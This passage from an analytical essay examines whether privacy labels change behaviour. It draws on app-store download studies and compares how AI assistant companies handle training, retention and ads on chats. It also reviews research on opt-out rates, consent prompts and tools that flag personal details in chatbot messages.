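Developers may also have moved some of their advertising to Android, which would exaggerate the effect further. Suppose an app has 100 downloads a week on each system, and this shift moves five of them from iPhone to Android, leaving 95 on iPhone and 105 on Android. iPhone downloads have then fallen nearly 10% relative to Android downloads, though the app's total hasn't changed.

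Li and Tsai, in *Mobile Apps and Targeted Advertising*, estimate that Apple's limits on tracking reduced new downloads by about 4%. Spread over the whole period after the labels arrived, that would account for about two of the 13 percentage points. This figure is rough because it assumes the limits affected the apps in both studies equally and ignores any shift of advertising to Android. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, found that the app market as a whole remained stable after the prompt arrived. But their evidence is mainly about whether developers stayed in the market, which they could do with fewer downloads.

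The timing is better evidence that labels had some effect of their own. Several hundred apps a day published labels in the second half of December 2020, four months before the prompt. In the week-by-week estimates for apps that track users, the iPhone version began to lose ground in the week its label appeared. The prompt can't have caused those early losses. Bian and colleagues attribute the later widening of the gap to growing awareness of the labels, but the prompt could also have caused it.

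The prompt also doesn't explain well why downloads fell less for popular apps. Li and Tsai found that the tracking limits mainly affected large apps that relied on other companies' data to find users. If the prompt had caused most of the fall in downloads, they should have fallen more for large apps than for small ones.

Labels usually arrived with an app update, which might itself have affected downloads. To test this, Bian and colleagues pretended that each label had appeared with the app's first update after 14 December 2019, a year before the real policy. They found no effect, so neither updates nor the Christmas season is likely to explain the result. Jin also asked whether developers of intrusive apps had delayed updates. The estimate barely changed when Bian and colleagues treated every app as if it had received its label on the policy's first day.

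Jin also asks why developers changed so little if customers reacted so strongly. Only 1% to 2.6% of apps updated their labels in any quarter. Collecting less data might have cost developers more than the lost downloads did, or they may not have believed that the labels caused the losses.

The share prices of companies with apps also fell by 5.7% to 8.2%, relative to the usual benchmarks, in the six months after their most popular app got its label. But for most companies, the tracking prompt arrived during those six months. Jin points out that investors reacted to the prompt immediately, whereas most of the fall after the labels came about 60 days later.

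Google's labels allow the reverse test. They became compulsory in July 2022, more than a year after the iPhone versions of the same apps got theirs. If labels reduce downloads, downloads of the Android versions should then have fallen relative to the iPhone versions. Kummer and Schulte (2019) studied 300,000 Google Play apps before either company had labels, and found that people took privacy into account when choosing between apps. But their comparison can't show how much difference a label would make.

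Labels probably reduced downloads of apps that track users, but by less than the headline figure of 14%. The early losses are difficult to explain otherwise, but the later ones can't be fully attributed to labels because the tracking prompt may have caused some of them.

### Substitutes, and the cost of leaving an assistant

A person who dislikes an app's label can act on it only if she is willing to do without the app or switch to another. Bian and colleagues therefore expected labels to hurt apps less if they were hard to replace, and used popularity to identify those apps. Downloads of apps in the top tenth of their category by market share fell by 5.9 percentage points less than those of other apps, which is almost half the effect. Older apps also lost fewer downloads. They found no clear differences of this kind in revenue.

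Popularity is an imperfect guide to how replaceable an app is. People often look for a famous app by name, so its label might have little effect even if a perfect substitute were listed next to it. In a talk about his team's experiments, Kelley distinguished apps that come with the phone, apps from a brand people already know and apps they pick from the store to fill a need. A label is most likely to change the choice of someone who is trying to fill a need and hasn't settled on a product.

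The survey by Balash and colleagues avoids this problem because its apps were hypothetical. Beforehand, 62% of people were at least somewhat concerned about how a social media app would use their information, compared with 34% for a note-taking app. Yet the same label put people off the social media app less than the note-taking app. They may have expected the social media app to collect more, or felt they couldn't replace it.

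A privacy label can make the difference between two products obvious without making it easy to switch. For example, 9to5Mac's *Do an app's privacy labels influence your decision to download it?* (2025) contrasts Signal, which collects almost no data, with Facebook Messenger, which collects a great deal. But a Messenger user who moves to Signal can only message friends who also use it.

Bian and colleagues looked at 1,284 apps that were popular in all ten countries they studied. After the labels appeared, downloads of the apps that collected the most data fell in every country, and downloads of those that collected the least rose. This is the best sign that labels made people switch apps rather than just give them up, though the estimates are imprecise.

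These data end more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so applying the findings to AI assistants is an inference. Assistants should be easier to replace than most popular apps, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do many of the same things and people can use them without their friends joining. But the shoppers in Pittsburgh had to compare their options, while people who go looking for ChatGPT, or who find Gemini already on their phone, may never compare it with its rivals.

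Apple's labels also aren't well suited to showing how assistants differ. They list six purposes for collecting data, including advertising, analytics and making the app work, but training AI models isn't one of them. They have no entry for how long data is kept. Two assistants could have identical labels even if only one trained on conversations.

People who already use an assistant will switch only if a rival's better privacy practices are worth the trouble of leaving. The download figures mostly describe people who are new to an app and have no saved conversations to lose. About half of the US adults in the Pew survey already used chatbots, so a label introduced now would reach many people who do have saved conversations to lose.

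Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 new users and 1,000 established ones read labels showing that a rival assistant keeps less of their data. The value they place on this is spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. They all think the rival's answers are slightly worse, which takes away 3 points, so 700 of the new users choose the rival. Established users would also lose their saved conversations and have to learn new habits, which takes away another 5 points, so only 200 of them switch. If everyone valued the difference between the labels half as much, 400 new users would still choose the rival, but no established user would switch.

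The saved conversations that make an assistant hard to leave are also the data its privacy label describes. A woman who has discussed her health with one assistant for a year has a lot to protect, but moving to a rival protects only what she types afterwards. The first company still has her old conversations unless she deletes them and the company honours the request. To get equally useful answers from the rival, she would have to tell a second company the same things.

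Someone who already uses two assistants can act on a privacy label without leaving either one. She can easily take her sensitive questions to the one with the better label, much as one woman kept her conversations about mental health to Claude. Download figures and chart positions wouldn't record that choice, so studies that rely on them could miss the easiest way for a label to change which assistant people use.

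## What AI assistants do with conversations, and who changes the settings

A user who dislikes what an assistant does with her conversations can often change a setting instead of leaving. If a label doesn't lead her to change a setting, it is unlikely to lead her to move to another company. But a label can only direct her to the settings a company provides, and these often turn off less than she might expect.

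### What companies do by default

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers in their study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) train on consumers' chats by default. Developers usually leave business customers' chats out of training unless those customers opt in.

The researchers had trouble establishing even this much because companies often left important practices out of their main privacy policy and described them in separate notices or FAQs. They had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. Amazon's policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.

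Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. He also found that training on conversations was the usual default, although DeepSeek's documents left its default unclear. Like King and colleagues, he studied what companies tell users and did not examine what they do on their servers.

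The table below compares the practices of five companies. The OpenAI row draws on help pages from late 2026, including *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Anthropic and Google entries describe practices as of February 2026, except for Google's 18-month period, which dates from May 2025. The training and retention entries for Meta and Microsoft also date from May 2025, so they are the most likely to have changed. Their advertising entries come from *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), which cites news coverage of Meta's plans.

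| Company | Training on chats | How long it keeps chats | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default; users can switch it off and keep their history | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | On the Free and Go plans |
| Anthropic | On by default; users can switch it off | In back-end systems, up to five years with training on, or 30 days with it off | None |
| Google | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with Keep Activity off | None in Gemini |
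| Meta | On by default, with no clear way to refuse | As long as Meta considers it necessary | In October 2025, planned to target ads using AI chats |
| Microsoft | On by default; users can opt out | Deletes them periodically | Ads in Copilot |

Most companies have similar practices on training with conversations, so a label's entry on training would be more likely to lead readers to the training setting than to another assistant. Companies differ more on retention and advertising.

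Opting out of training also has different consequences on different assistants. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep her chat history. Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both, so if she keeps her ordinary chats out of training, she can't return to them later. That matters if she has described a rash in detail and wants to continue the conversation after seeing a doctor.

If people weigh drawbacks against benefits, as the privacy calculus assumes, a larger share of users should opt out on ChatGPT than on Gemini. If similar users opted out at about the same rate on both, the drawbacks of opting out would probably not be what stops people.

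### What the switches leave on

Opting out of training doesn't always keep a chat out of training. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if she has opted out. For example, a woman who opted out because of her health chats would make one available for training by giving a thumbs-up to an answer about her rash. Christakis found the same exception at xAI, which develops Grok.

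OpenAI makes another exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity. It also has separate controls for voice chats and for Codex, its coding tool. Even if a user has opted out, Anthropic may use chats flagged by its safety systems to improve those systems. The entry "Users can opt out: yes" might fit on a label, but it would be true of companies whose opt-outs cover quite different things.

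The training switch also only partly limits who reads a chat. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out removes only the last reason. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before human reviewers see them, but keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years, and the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven.

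Disconnecting a chat from an account doesn't make it anonymous, because people often identify themselves in what they type. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the chat data they received. Of the six developers, only Microsoft said it removed details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training on them.

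Memory, which lets an assistant use details from one conversation in later ones, usually has its own setting. King and colleagues found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered this kind of personalisation, and that Microsoft and OpenAI turned it on by default. In ChatGPT, switching off training leaves memory on, so the assistant may still bring up a rash that a user mentioned a month earlier. Even a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on or save to the user's history, can draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off before starting the chat.

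Memory can also affect the ads a user sees. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on its Free and Go plans. According to Christakis, OpenAI personalised the ads by default and could use past chats and memories to choose them. If a user turns personalisation off, OpenAI still matches ads to the current conversation. Free users can refuse ads altogether, but they then get fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

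OpenAI doesn't share chats with advertisers, but it can still use them to choose ads. A label that covered only sharing would leave out this important use of the data.

In Europe, OpenAI has promised to ask users before it personalises their ads, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. If they decline, it chooses ads using the current topic and limited information such as their general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI therefore uses different defaults for the same feature in Europe and the United States. If it published the share of users with personalised ads in each region, a much higher share in the United States would suggest that the default matters. It wouldn't prove this, because Americans and Europeans may feel differently about advertising, and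 the European prompt also draws attention to the choice.

Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would not have ads, though it has not ruled out adding them later. The company evidently expects ads in an assistant to affect whether people choose it. But people may avoid ads because they find them annoying, so even a successful campaign would be weak evidence that people choose assistants for privacy.

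Users could ask the assistant itself about their privacy instead of reading the documents. Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. Each first described the risk as very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or using a private mode. As he points out, language models can be wrong about their own companies' practices, so their answers cannot replace a label.

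### What outsiders can check

Researchers can't see whether a company trains on a chat, but they can record what its website sends to other companies. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and captured the data that each site sent while it loaded and answered. Seventeen of the 20 contacted at least one outside company.

Most of these sites didn't send outside companies the text of the conversation, but three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did. Fifteen chatbots sent outside companies the conversation's web address or an identifier for it. An identifier doesn't reveal what someone typed, but it lets the recipient link other information to the same chat.

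The best-known assistants exposed less, but at least one still exposed some data. Claude's website put a keyword from the conversation in the page title. A customer-support tool from Intercom collected that title. It also received the user's name and email address when the page loaded, even if the user never opened the tool.

Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai were the only chatbots that contacted no third parties. Gemini is in this group partly because the researchers treated Google Analytics, which it sent data to, as part of the same company. Another chatbot sending the same data there would have counted as contacting a third party. A label with "Third parties: none" for Gemini could therefore be accurate and still make Google seem more private than a smaller company that has to use someone else's analytics.

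Jazlan and colleagues also compared the traffic with the chatbots' privacy policies. Eight policies described types of recipient, or reasons for sharing data, without naming the outside companies the researchers had observed. The policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but not Clarity, which had received the text of the conversation. A label that copied those policies would omit the same companies.

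Seven of the chatbots had a private or temporary mode, and none of the seven exposed the conversation or the user's identity to a third party in that mode. Companies mainly describe these modes as limiting retention, training and personalisation, so users may not know about this further protection.

These results come from one short question asked only in Chrome, which didn't block trackers. A longer conversation or a phone app might expose different data. The method also can't detect data that a company passes on from its own servers, so it can find omissions in a label's "Third parties" row but can't confirm that the row is complete.

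### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in or submitted feedback. In August 2025, it announced that it would be able to train on chats unless users switched this off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It also emailed users about the change.

Existing users had until late September to accept the new terms. The pop-up asking them to accept included a switch called "Help improve Claude", which Anthropic had set to on. Anyone who accepted the terms without turning the switch off agreed to let Anthropic use their conversations for training. New users now see the choice when they sign up.

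The switch also determined how long Anthropic could keep chats in its back-end systems: up to five years with training on, and 30 days with it off. The five-year period no longer applied to a chat once the user deleted it. According to Christakis, reopening an old conversation after accepting the terms made it subject to the new setting. A user who switched training off later would keep new chats out of future training, but perhaps not out of training that had already begun.

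The pop-up was a blocking control in one sense, because users eventually had to accept the terms to continue, but it didn't make them decide about training. The training switch was already on, so Anthropic counted people who hadn't made a choice as having agreed. If Anthropic had instead offered "Allow training" and "Don't allow training" with neither selected, every user who continued would have had to choose.

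The share of users who switched training off would be unusually informative because the switch was on a screen that every existing user had to get past, although some probably clicked through without reading it. When a switch is in a settings menu, a low opt-out rate may only mean that few people found it.

Comparing that share with the share who had opted in under the old default would be even more useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% had turned training on before the change and 30% turned it off afterwards. The other 66% would have left the setting alone both times, so Anthropic's default would have determined whether it trained on their chats. If they had kept the default because they didn't understand it, a label might change their settings. But the comparison assumes that the old setting was as easy to notice as the pop-up, which is unlikely.

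Even an exact opt-out rate would be hard to interpret. Some people may have switched training off because they did not want Anthropic to keep their chats for five years, and might not have minded training by itself. The rate would also leave out anyone who refused the new terms and stopped using Claude, and these people may have been the most concerned.

Any company that lets users turn off training on their conversations can count how many do. OpenAI's help page explains how to turn it off but doesn't include the number of users who have.

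### Not knowing about the switch, and leaving it on

Surveys are a weaker substitute for these figures. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 UK chatbot users, of whom only 61 had known that they could opt out of training and only 15 said they had done so. Because most users had not known about the option, the 93% who did not report opting out are not clear evidence of the privacy paradox. If the 15 who opted out were all among the 61 who knew they could, the sample divides as follows.

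| Group | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know they could opt out | 150 | 71% |
| Knew, but hadn't opted out | 46 | 22% |
| Knew, and had opted out | 15 | 7% |

Malki and colleagues give the number of people who knew but hadn't opted out as 41. It should probably be 46, because they also describe this group as three-quarters of the 61 who knew. If the number were 41, then 20 people would have opted out, not 15.

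About three-quarters of the people who left training on didn't know they could turn it off. Most of them probably knew about training itself, since 76% of the whole sample had already heard that companies use chats to improve their models. They could learn from a few words on a label that they can refuse.

If a label told these 150 people about the switch, and they used it as often as those who already knew about it, about 37 more would opt out, raising the share of users who had opted out from 7% to 25%. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the 61 may have known about the switch only because they were worried enough to look for it. Even on this estimate, three-quarters of users would leave training on. Someone who looked only at the total could therefore conclude that most people ignored the label, even though it had more than tripled the number of opt-outs.

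Some of the 46 who knew about the switch may have had a good reason to leave it alone, if they wanted to keep a record of their chats. Malki and colleagues quote OpenAI guidance under which new chats stayed out of training while the user's history was turned off. ChatGPT users can now opt out of training and keep their history.

Others may not have minded. Participants rated their concern about ten practices and risks from 1 to 5, and training concerned them least. About 74% gave it a 1 or 2, and only 9% gave it a 4 or 5. That 9% is close to the 7% who had opted out, though the totals don't show whether they were mostly the same people. If they were, there would be almost no privacy paradox for this setting, because nearly everyone who was highly concerned about training would have opted out.

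People were more concerned about employees reading their chats. About 25% rated this a 4 or 5, and only 40% had heard of it before the survey. OpenAI's staff may read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out, so a label could mention this next to the training switch. That might persuade people to opt out even if they don't mind a model learning from what they type.

Malki and colleagues also showed participants a mock-up of a settings page and asked what opting out would do. 54% correctly answered that it would stop future training but leave what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from their past chats. People who believe this have little reason to opt out early, because they think they can undo the training at any time. If they learned from a label that opting out works only from now on, some might do it sooner,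 though others who had used the assistant for years might decide it was too late to bother.

The remaining 10% thought the company would continue to train on their data even if they opted out. Resigned users would be expected to believe this, but the belief was too rare to explain most of the inaction, although people might trust an unbranded mock-up more than a real company. Some participants did express cynicism about privacy in their own words.

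Many also had mistaken beliefs about deletion. Nearly all expected the company to permanently delete their chats within a few days of being asked, and almost half expected the model to lose what it had learned from those chats just as quickly. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete chats, and longer if it has a legal or security reason. In 2025, for example, a court order in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

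Far more people had deleted their chat history than had opted out of training. About half the sample knew they could delete it, and nearly two-thirds of those people (31% of the sample) had done so. Only a quarter of those who knew about the training switch had used it. Deleting a chat has a visible result and hides the chat from anyone else who uses the device, while opting out of training changes nothing the user can see. These figures suggest that people use the privacy controls they know about, at least when they can see what the controls do.

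### When people have to choose

Apple's tracking prompt, which made the effect of app-store labels hard to isolate, requires iPhone users to decide whether an app can track them. They can't put off answering it, whereas apps could previously track them unless they opted out.

Other companies must use Apple's wording when they ask a user for permission to "track" her. When Apple asks permission to personalise its own ads, it avoids that word, describes personalised ads in positive terms and makes the accept button more prominent.

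In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of Apple's prompt asking users to share their data on 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each person one version and, separately, a company that was supposedly asking. Of those who saw the wording for other companies' apps, 13% chose to share their data, compared with 25% of those who saw the wording Apple uses for itself.

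Both prompts required an answer, so the difference must come from the wording or layout rather than a default, although the experiment can't separate the effects of wording and layout. Trust in Apple doesn't explain the difference, because when Apple was the company asking, about 27% agreed under its own wording and 14% under the wording it requires of other companies.

Two of the researchers worked for Meta, which relies on targeted advertising and has an interest in showing that Apple's prompt is unfair. Random assignment makes it harder for that interest to distort the comparison. A bigger limitation is that participants only reported which button they would press.

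The researchers asked half of the participants beforehand whether they liked personalised ads. They estimate that the tracking wording reduced agreement by 15.1 percentage points among those who said they did, but their model implies a fall about twice as large, from 62% to 32%. They seem to have reached the smaller figure by adding two average effects that don't apply to this group. Among people who didn't say they liked personalised ads, agreement fell from 14% to 7%.

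These figures contradict the strong version of the privacy paradox, because people's stated preferences predicted their choices well under either wording. But when the prompt used the word "track", most of the people who said they liked personalised ads refused to share the data those ads require, which is the opposite of the usual gap between stated preferences and behaviour.

The tracking wording didn't make people better informed. About 75% of those who saw it wrongly thought that agreeing would give the app access to their location, compared with 66% of those who saw the wording Apple uses for itself. Some people may therefore have refused because they thought the app was asking for their location. Baviskar and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by DeGiulio and colleagues, in which an extra screen of information before the tracking prompt had no significant effect on whether people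 agreed.

These results are not directly comparable with Malki and colleagues' survey, because the two studies covered different uses of data. When people had to find a switch, 7% refused training, whereas at least 75% refused to share data when a prompt asked them directly. Being asked probably explains part of that difference. But training was the use that worried Malki's participants least, so a prompt about training might well get more people to agree than one about sharing data did.

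If an AI company introduced a label and a prompt like Apple's together, a rise in opt-outs wouldn't show that the label had worked, because the prompt could have caused it. The wording of the switch could also affect the result. OpenAI calls its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise for making users feel guilty about refusing. Renaming it "Train on my chats" might lead more people to turn it off, including many who already knew what it did.

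## Whether notices change what people type into a chatbot

Users who never open the settings still decide how much to reveal in each message. Tran and colleagues found that 82% of the ChatGPT users they surveyed rated chats as sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health, which they call a "stark disconnect". Some had also discussed their finances (35%), sought mental health support (27%) or asked for legal guidance (13%).

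### Whether there is a gap to close

These percentages don't show whether people who regard their chats as sensitive are less careful than they want to be. At least 29% of respondents must have both rated chats as sensitive and discussed health. But the percentages would be the same if, out of every 100 respondents, 35 of the 82 who rated chats as sensitive and 12 of the other 18 had discussed health. In that case, the people who rated chats as sensitive would be much less likely to discuss their health.

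Even someone who did both isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because a woman who wants advice about a rash has to describe it. It would be stranger if she typed in something she minded revealing that wasn't needed for the answer, such as her surname. The survey's category of "health or wellness advice" could also include a question about stretching before a run.

People seem to be more careful with some kinds of information than others. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 US chatbot users which kinds of information they would hesitate to share. About 95% chose credit card numbers, 83% phone numbers and 70% medical information. The researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. Zufferey and colleagues surveyed 422 people and found that chatbot users often shared information about their health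 and lifestyle but rarely shared identifiers or passwords. However, people who were more concerned did not share less, which fits the strong version of the privacy paradox.

The concern that Tran and colleagues measured was also fairly mild. On average, respondents rated their agreement that they had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations at 64 out of 100, where 50 was neutral. The researchers call the concerns strong, but the statistical test they cite shows only that the average was reliably above 50.

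Sensitivity ratings are also a weak guide to what people will share with whom. Respondents rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than emails. But when Tran and colleagues asked how willing they were to let a chatbot use each to personalise its answers, they averaged 63 out of 100 for their chat history and 17 for their email. That makes sense if people care about where information goes, because the chatbot already has the chats.

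### Which facts change people's judgement

Tran and colleagues also tested which facts about a data practice affect what people think of it. Each respondent rated 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, scoring from 0 to 100 how appropriate each one was and how much it would concern them. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways, including who received the conversations, why, and whether the user had agreed.

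| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| User knew nothing about it, instead of giving consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User was informed, instead of giving consent | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big tech company received them, instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
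| Used to personalise advertising, instead of improving AI for users | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that people judge these practices by procedure, and they stress asking for consent. But respondents rated scenarios in which they had only been informed almost the same as those in which they had agreed, so their objection was to not knowing. This is encouraging for labels, which inform people without asking for their consent. However, respondents could assume they had been informed in the scenarios, whereas a real label informs only the people who read it.

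These effects are small. Together, consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details raised the appropriateness rating by about 7.5 points. With all three in place and a US hospital as the recipient, the estimated rating was 41, still on the disapproving side of the scale. A label that truthfully listed all these protections might therefore leave most readers disliking the practice.

Tran's experiment could have missed an effect of recipient or purpose as large as that of leaving identifying details in, because the margin of error on each comparison is about two points either way. Respondents also read 30 nearly identical paragraphs, and may have stopped noticing some of the details. Malki and colleagues' respondents rated practices one at a time, and were much more worried about some than about others. A label also lists practices one at a time, so its readers may distinguish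 between them more than Tran's respondents did.

The clearest suggestion for a label's content is to state whether the company removes names and other identifying details before anyone reads a conversation or a model trains on it. This would also help readers compare products, since Microsoft was the only developer in King and colleagues' study that said it removed such details before training. But respondents were judging what happened to conversations they had already had and didn't have to decide what to type next.

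### Private details late in a conversation

A label's effect on what people type also depends on when they reveal private details. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that users had made public through share links. A language model searched the users' messages for private details and flagged 8.1% of the conversations. Locations were the most common kind of detail, and health information made up less than 4% of the total.

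The true share of conversations with private details may be much higher. Three experts read a sample of 200 conversations and found private details in 31 of the 117 that the model had labeled as having none. If those 117 are typical of all the conversations the model labeled that way, about three in ten of all the conversations contained private details.

Of the 2,036 conversations that were too long for the model to process in one piece, 20% contained a private detail, about two and a half times the overall rate. But these conversations also contained far more text and had to be split into about five chunks each, on average. If each chunk were as likely to contain a private detail as an entire short conversation, a conversation of just three chunks would have a 22% chance of containing one. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that people become less careful as a conversation goes on.

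In the 407 long conversations with private details, 60% of those details came in the last quarter of the user's messages, compared with 13%, 12% and 15% in the first three quarters. Mollaeefar and colleagues say users may gradually lose awareness of privacy, perhaps because they come to feel at ease with the chatbot. They acknowledge that a task may instead need its specific details at the end.

The numbers fit the second explanation better. If people gradually relaxed, the share should rise steadily, but it barely changed until the last quarter and then quadrupled. The late details were also not especially intimate, since about 65% of the low-risk details came in the last quarter, compared with 54% of the high-risk ones. Someone drafting a complaint to her landlord might well add her name and address last without having lowered her guard. Some of the pattern could also come from the model's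 mistakes, since it often missed jobs and employers, which people may tend to mention early as background.

Whatever the reason, the timing is bad for labels. In a conversation with 40 user messages, the last quarter begins with the 31st. By then, the user would have sent 30 messages since seeing a label at the top of the conversation, and would have seen a label at sign-up even earlier.

Shared conversations are an unusual sample, though. Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that private chats probably contain more private details, because people choose to share conversations that they think are suitable for others to see. That is plausible, but people who create public links may also be less cautious than those who never do. Conversations worth sharing also often produce something finished, such as a letter or a travel plan, whereas most chats about a rash probably end when the user gets an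 answer. The sample could therefore exaggerate how often the private details come last.

### Notices that flag details before sending

Researchers have built several tools that catch private details just before they leave the user's computer. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* describes the most closely observed of these, a panel that ten computer science students tried in 2025. In two sessions, the students used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. The researchers had planted names, addresses, social security numbers and other details in the documents and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

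The first session had no panel. Eight students shared most of the planted details and showed no sign of thinking about privacy. One left out a few details early on and then stopped, and the other barely used the chatbot. No one opened the settings menu.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain kinds of detail. The panel highlighted each detail and offered to replace it with a label such as "[SSN]", a fake value or something vaguer. Nine students tried to send substantial amounts of private information. Three used the panel to disguise everything it flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Four students also began to delete details by hand before pressing send.

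The students' reasons mostly fit the privacy calculus. Eight of them considered whether the chatbot needed a detail for the task. For example, one kept the addresses roughly accurate so the chatbot could work out travel times, and several removed social security numbers because these were irrelevant to the question. Convenience also mattered. One student said he wouldn't normally disguise anything, but did so here because it took only a click.

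The researchers designed the panel not to flag health or financial details, to see whether students would protect these without help. Only one student looked for details the panel had missed. Four others noticed such details, or knew there might be some, and did nothing about them. A tool that reliably flags names could therefore leave people's symptoms and debts exposed, and perhaps make users think that whatever it hasn't flagged is safe.

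The panel also had shortcuts to two controls that were already in the menu, and five students used at least one of them. Four opted out of training. One of the four then stopped disguising details because he trusted the company's promise not to train on them. Another student said she would opt out, but left training on after reading ChatGPT's own description of the setting.

These results come from ten students at one university, and the panel session always came second, so some of the change may be due to practice. The students were pasting strangers' details, such as social security numbers, into a chatbot for a $70 gift card, and had little reason to protect that information. This probably made them less careful in both sessions than they would have been with their own documents.

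Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed the same ten students before and after the sessions. Beforehand, all ten said they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out, but most then pasted it in anyway. The researchers see this as an example of the privacy paradox. A lack of general knowledge probably doesn't explain it, since the students knew what to do. But someone who knows to leave out a social security number can still paste one in if they haven't noticed it on page six of a lease.

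The panel also had a privacy FAQ, which was the part most like a label. Two students opened it, and one of them read some of it. The students' ideas about what counts as sensitive hardly changed, but at least a week later all ten could describe ways to disguise a detail, compared with three before the study. They remembered the settings less well. Of the four who had opted out of training, only one mentioned that option when Hadi Nezhad and colleagues asked how users could protect themselves.

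Another tool, Rescriber, works in the browser, where it finds personal information in a message and offers to remove or generalise it. The panel's designers describe a study in which people used Rescriber with ChatGPT, partly for conversations they had prepared themselves. They tended to generalise details that the chatbot needed for context and to remove those it didn't need. The ten students weighed relevance in the same way, but here some of the material was the participants' own.

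Neither tool gives users much information about the company. *CLEAR*, an assistant built by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), is closer to a label. It identifies sensitive information as people are about to share it, summarises the relevant parts of the privacy policy and describes what could go wrong. They tested it with ChatGPT and with Gemini in Gmail and found that it improved people's understanding of data practices and risks, but that doesn't show whether people then shared less.

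### Being told and being given a tool

When people disguise details after seeing one of these panels, the cause could be the warning or the button. The distinction matters because a label can only provide information. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that partly separates the two. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about their use of AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. Afterwards, one group submitted their transcripts unchanged and a second could edit theirs freely. A third could also edit freely, but an AI system underlined personal details and offered to replace each one with a placeholder or something less specific.

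| Group | People | Personal details per message in the final transcript | Change made by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 66 | 0.247 | None |
| Free editing | 62 | 0.259 | Up 2.6% |
| AI-aided editing | 60 | 0.107 | Down 41.2% |

Letting people edit their answers without help did not improve their privacy. They mostly corrected typing errors or added to their answers, and some of the additions revealed more personal information. With AI help, 71% of people removed at least some personal details, compared with 23% of those who edited on their own. The answers edited with AI help were about as clear and relevant as those in the other groups.

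So the opportunity to edit isn't enough. The AI system both pointed out the details and made them easy to replace, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues think both helped, because the underlining made people aware of risks they had overlooked and the buttons saved them the effort of rewriting. Separating the two effects would have required a fourth group that saw the underlining but had to edit by hand. If that group had removed nearly as many details, information would explain most of the effect. Even then, the information would have been about the user's own words, such as "this is your employer's name", whereas a label describes what a company does with everyone's words.

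Telling people that an AI system would check their answers for privacy may itself have made them reveal less. Li and colleagues told the AI-aided group this before and during the interview. If editing removed 41% of that group's details and left 0.107 per message, the group must have started with about 0.18. That is about a quarter less than the other two groups, which started with about 0.25. The gap could also be due to chance or a difference in how the two figures were calculated, and the researchers don't test whether the notice caused it.

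People couldn't tell how well they had protected themselves. The two editing groups rated their sense of control over their privacy almost identically, at 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, although one group's transcripts contained more than twice as many personal details. A company that judged its privacy notice by asking users how protected they felt could easily keep a notice that didn't work.

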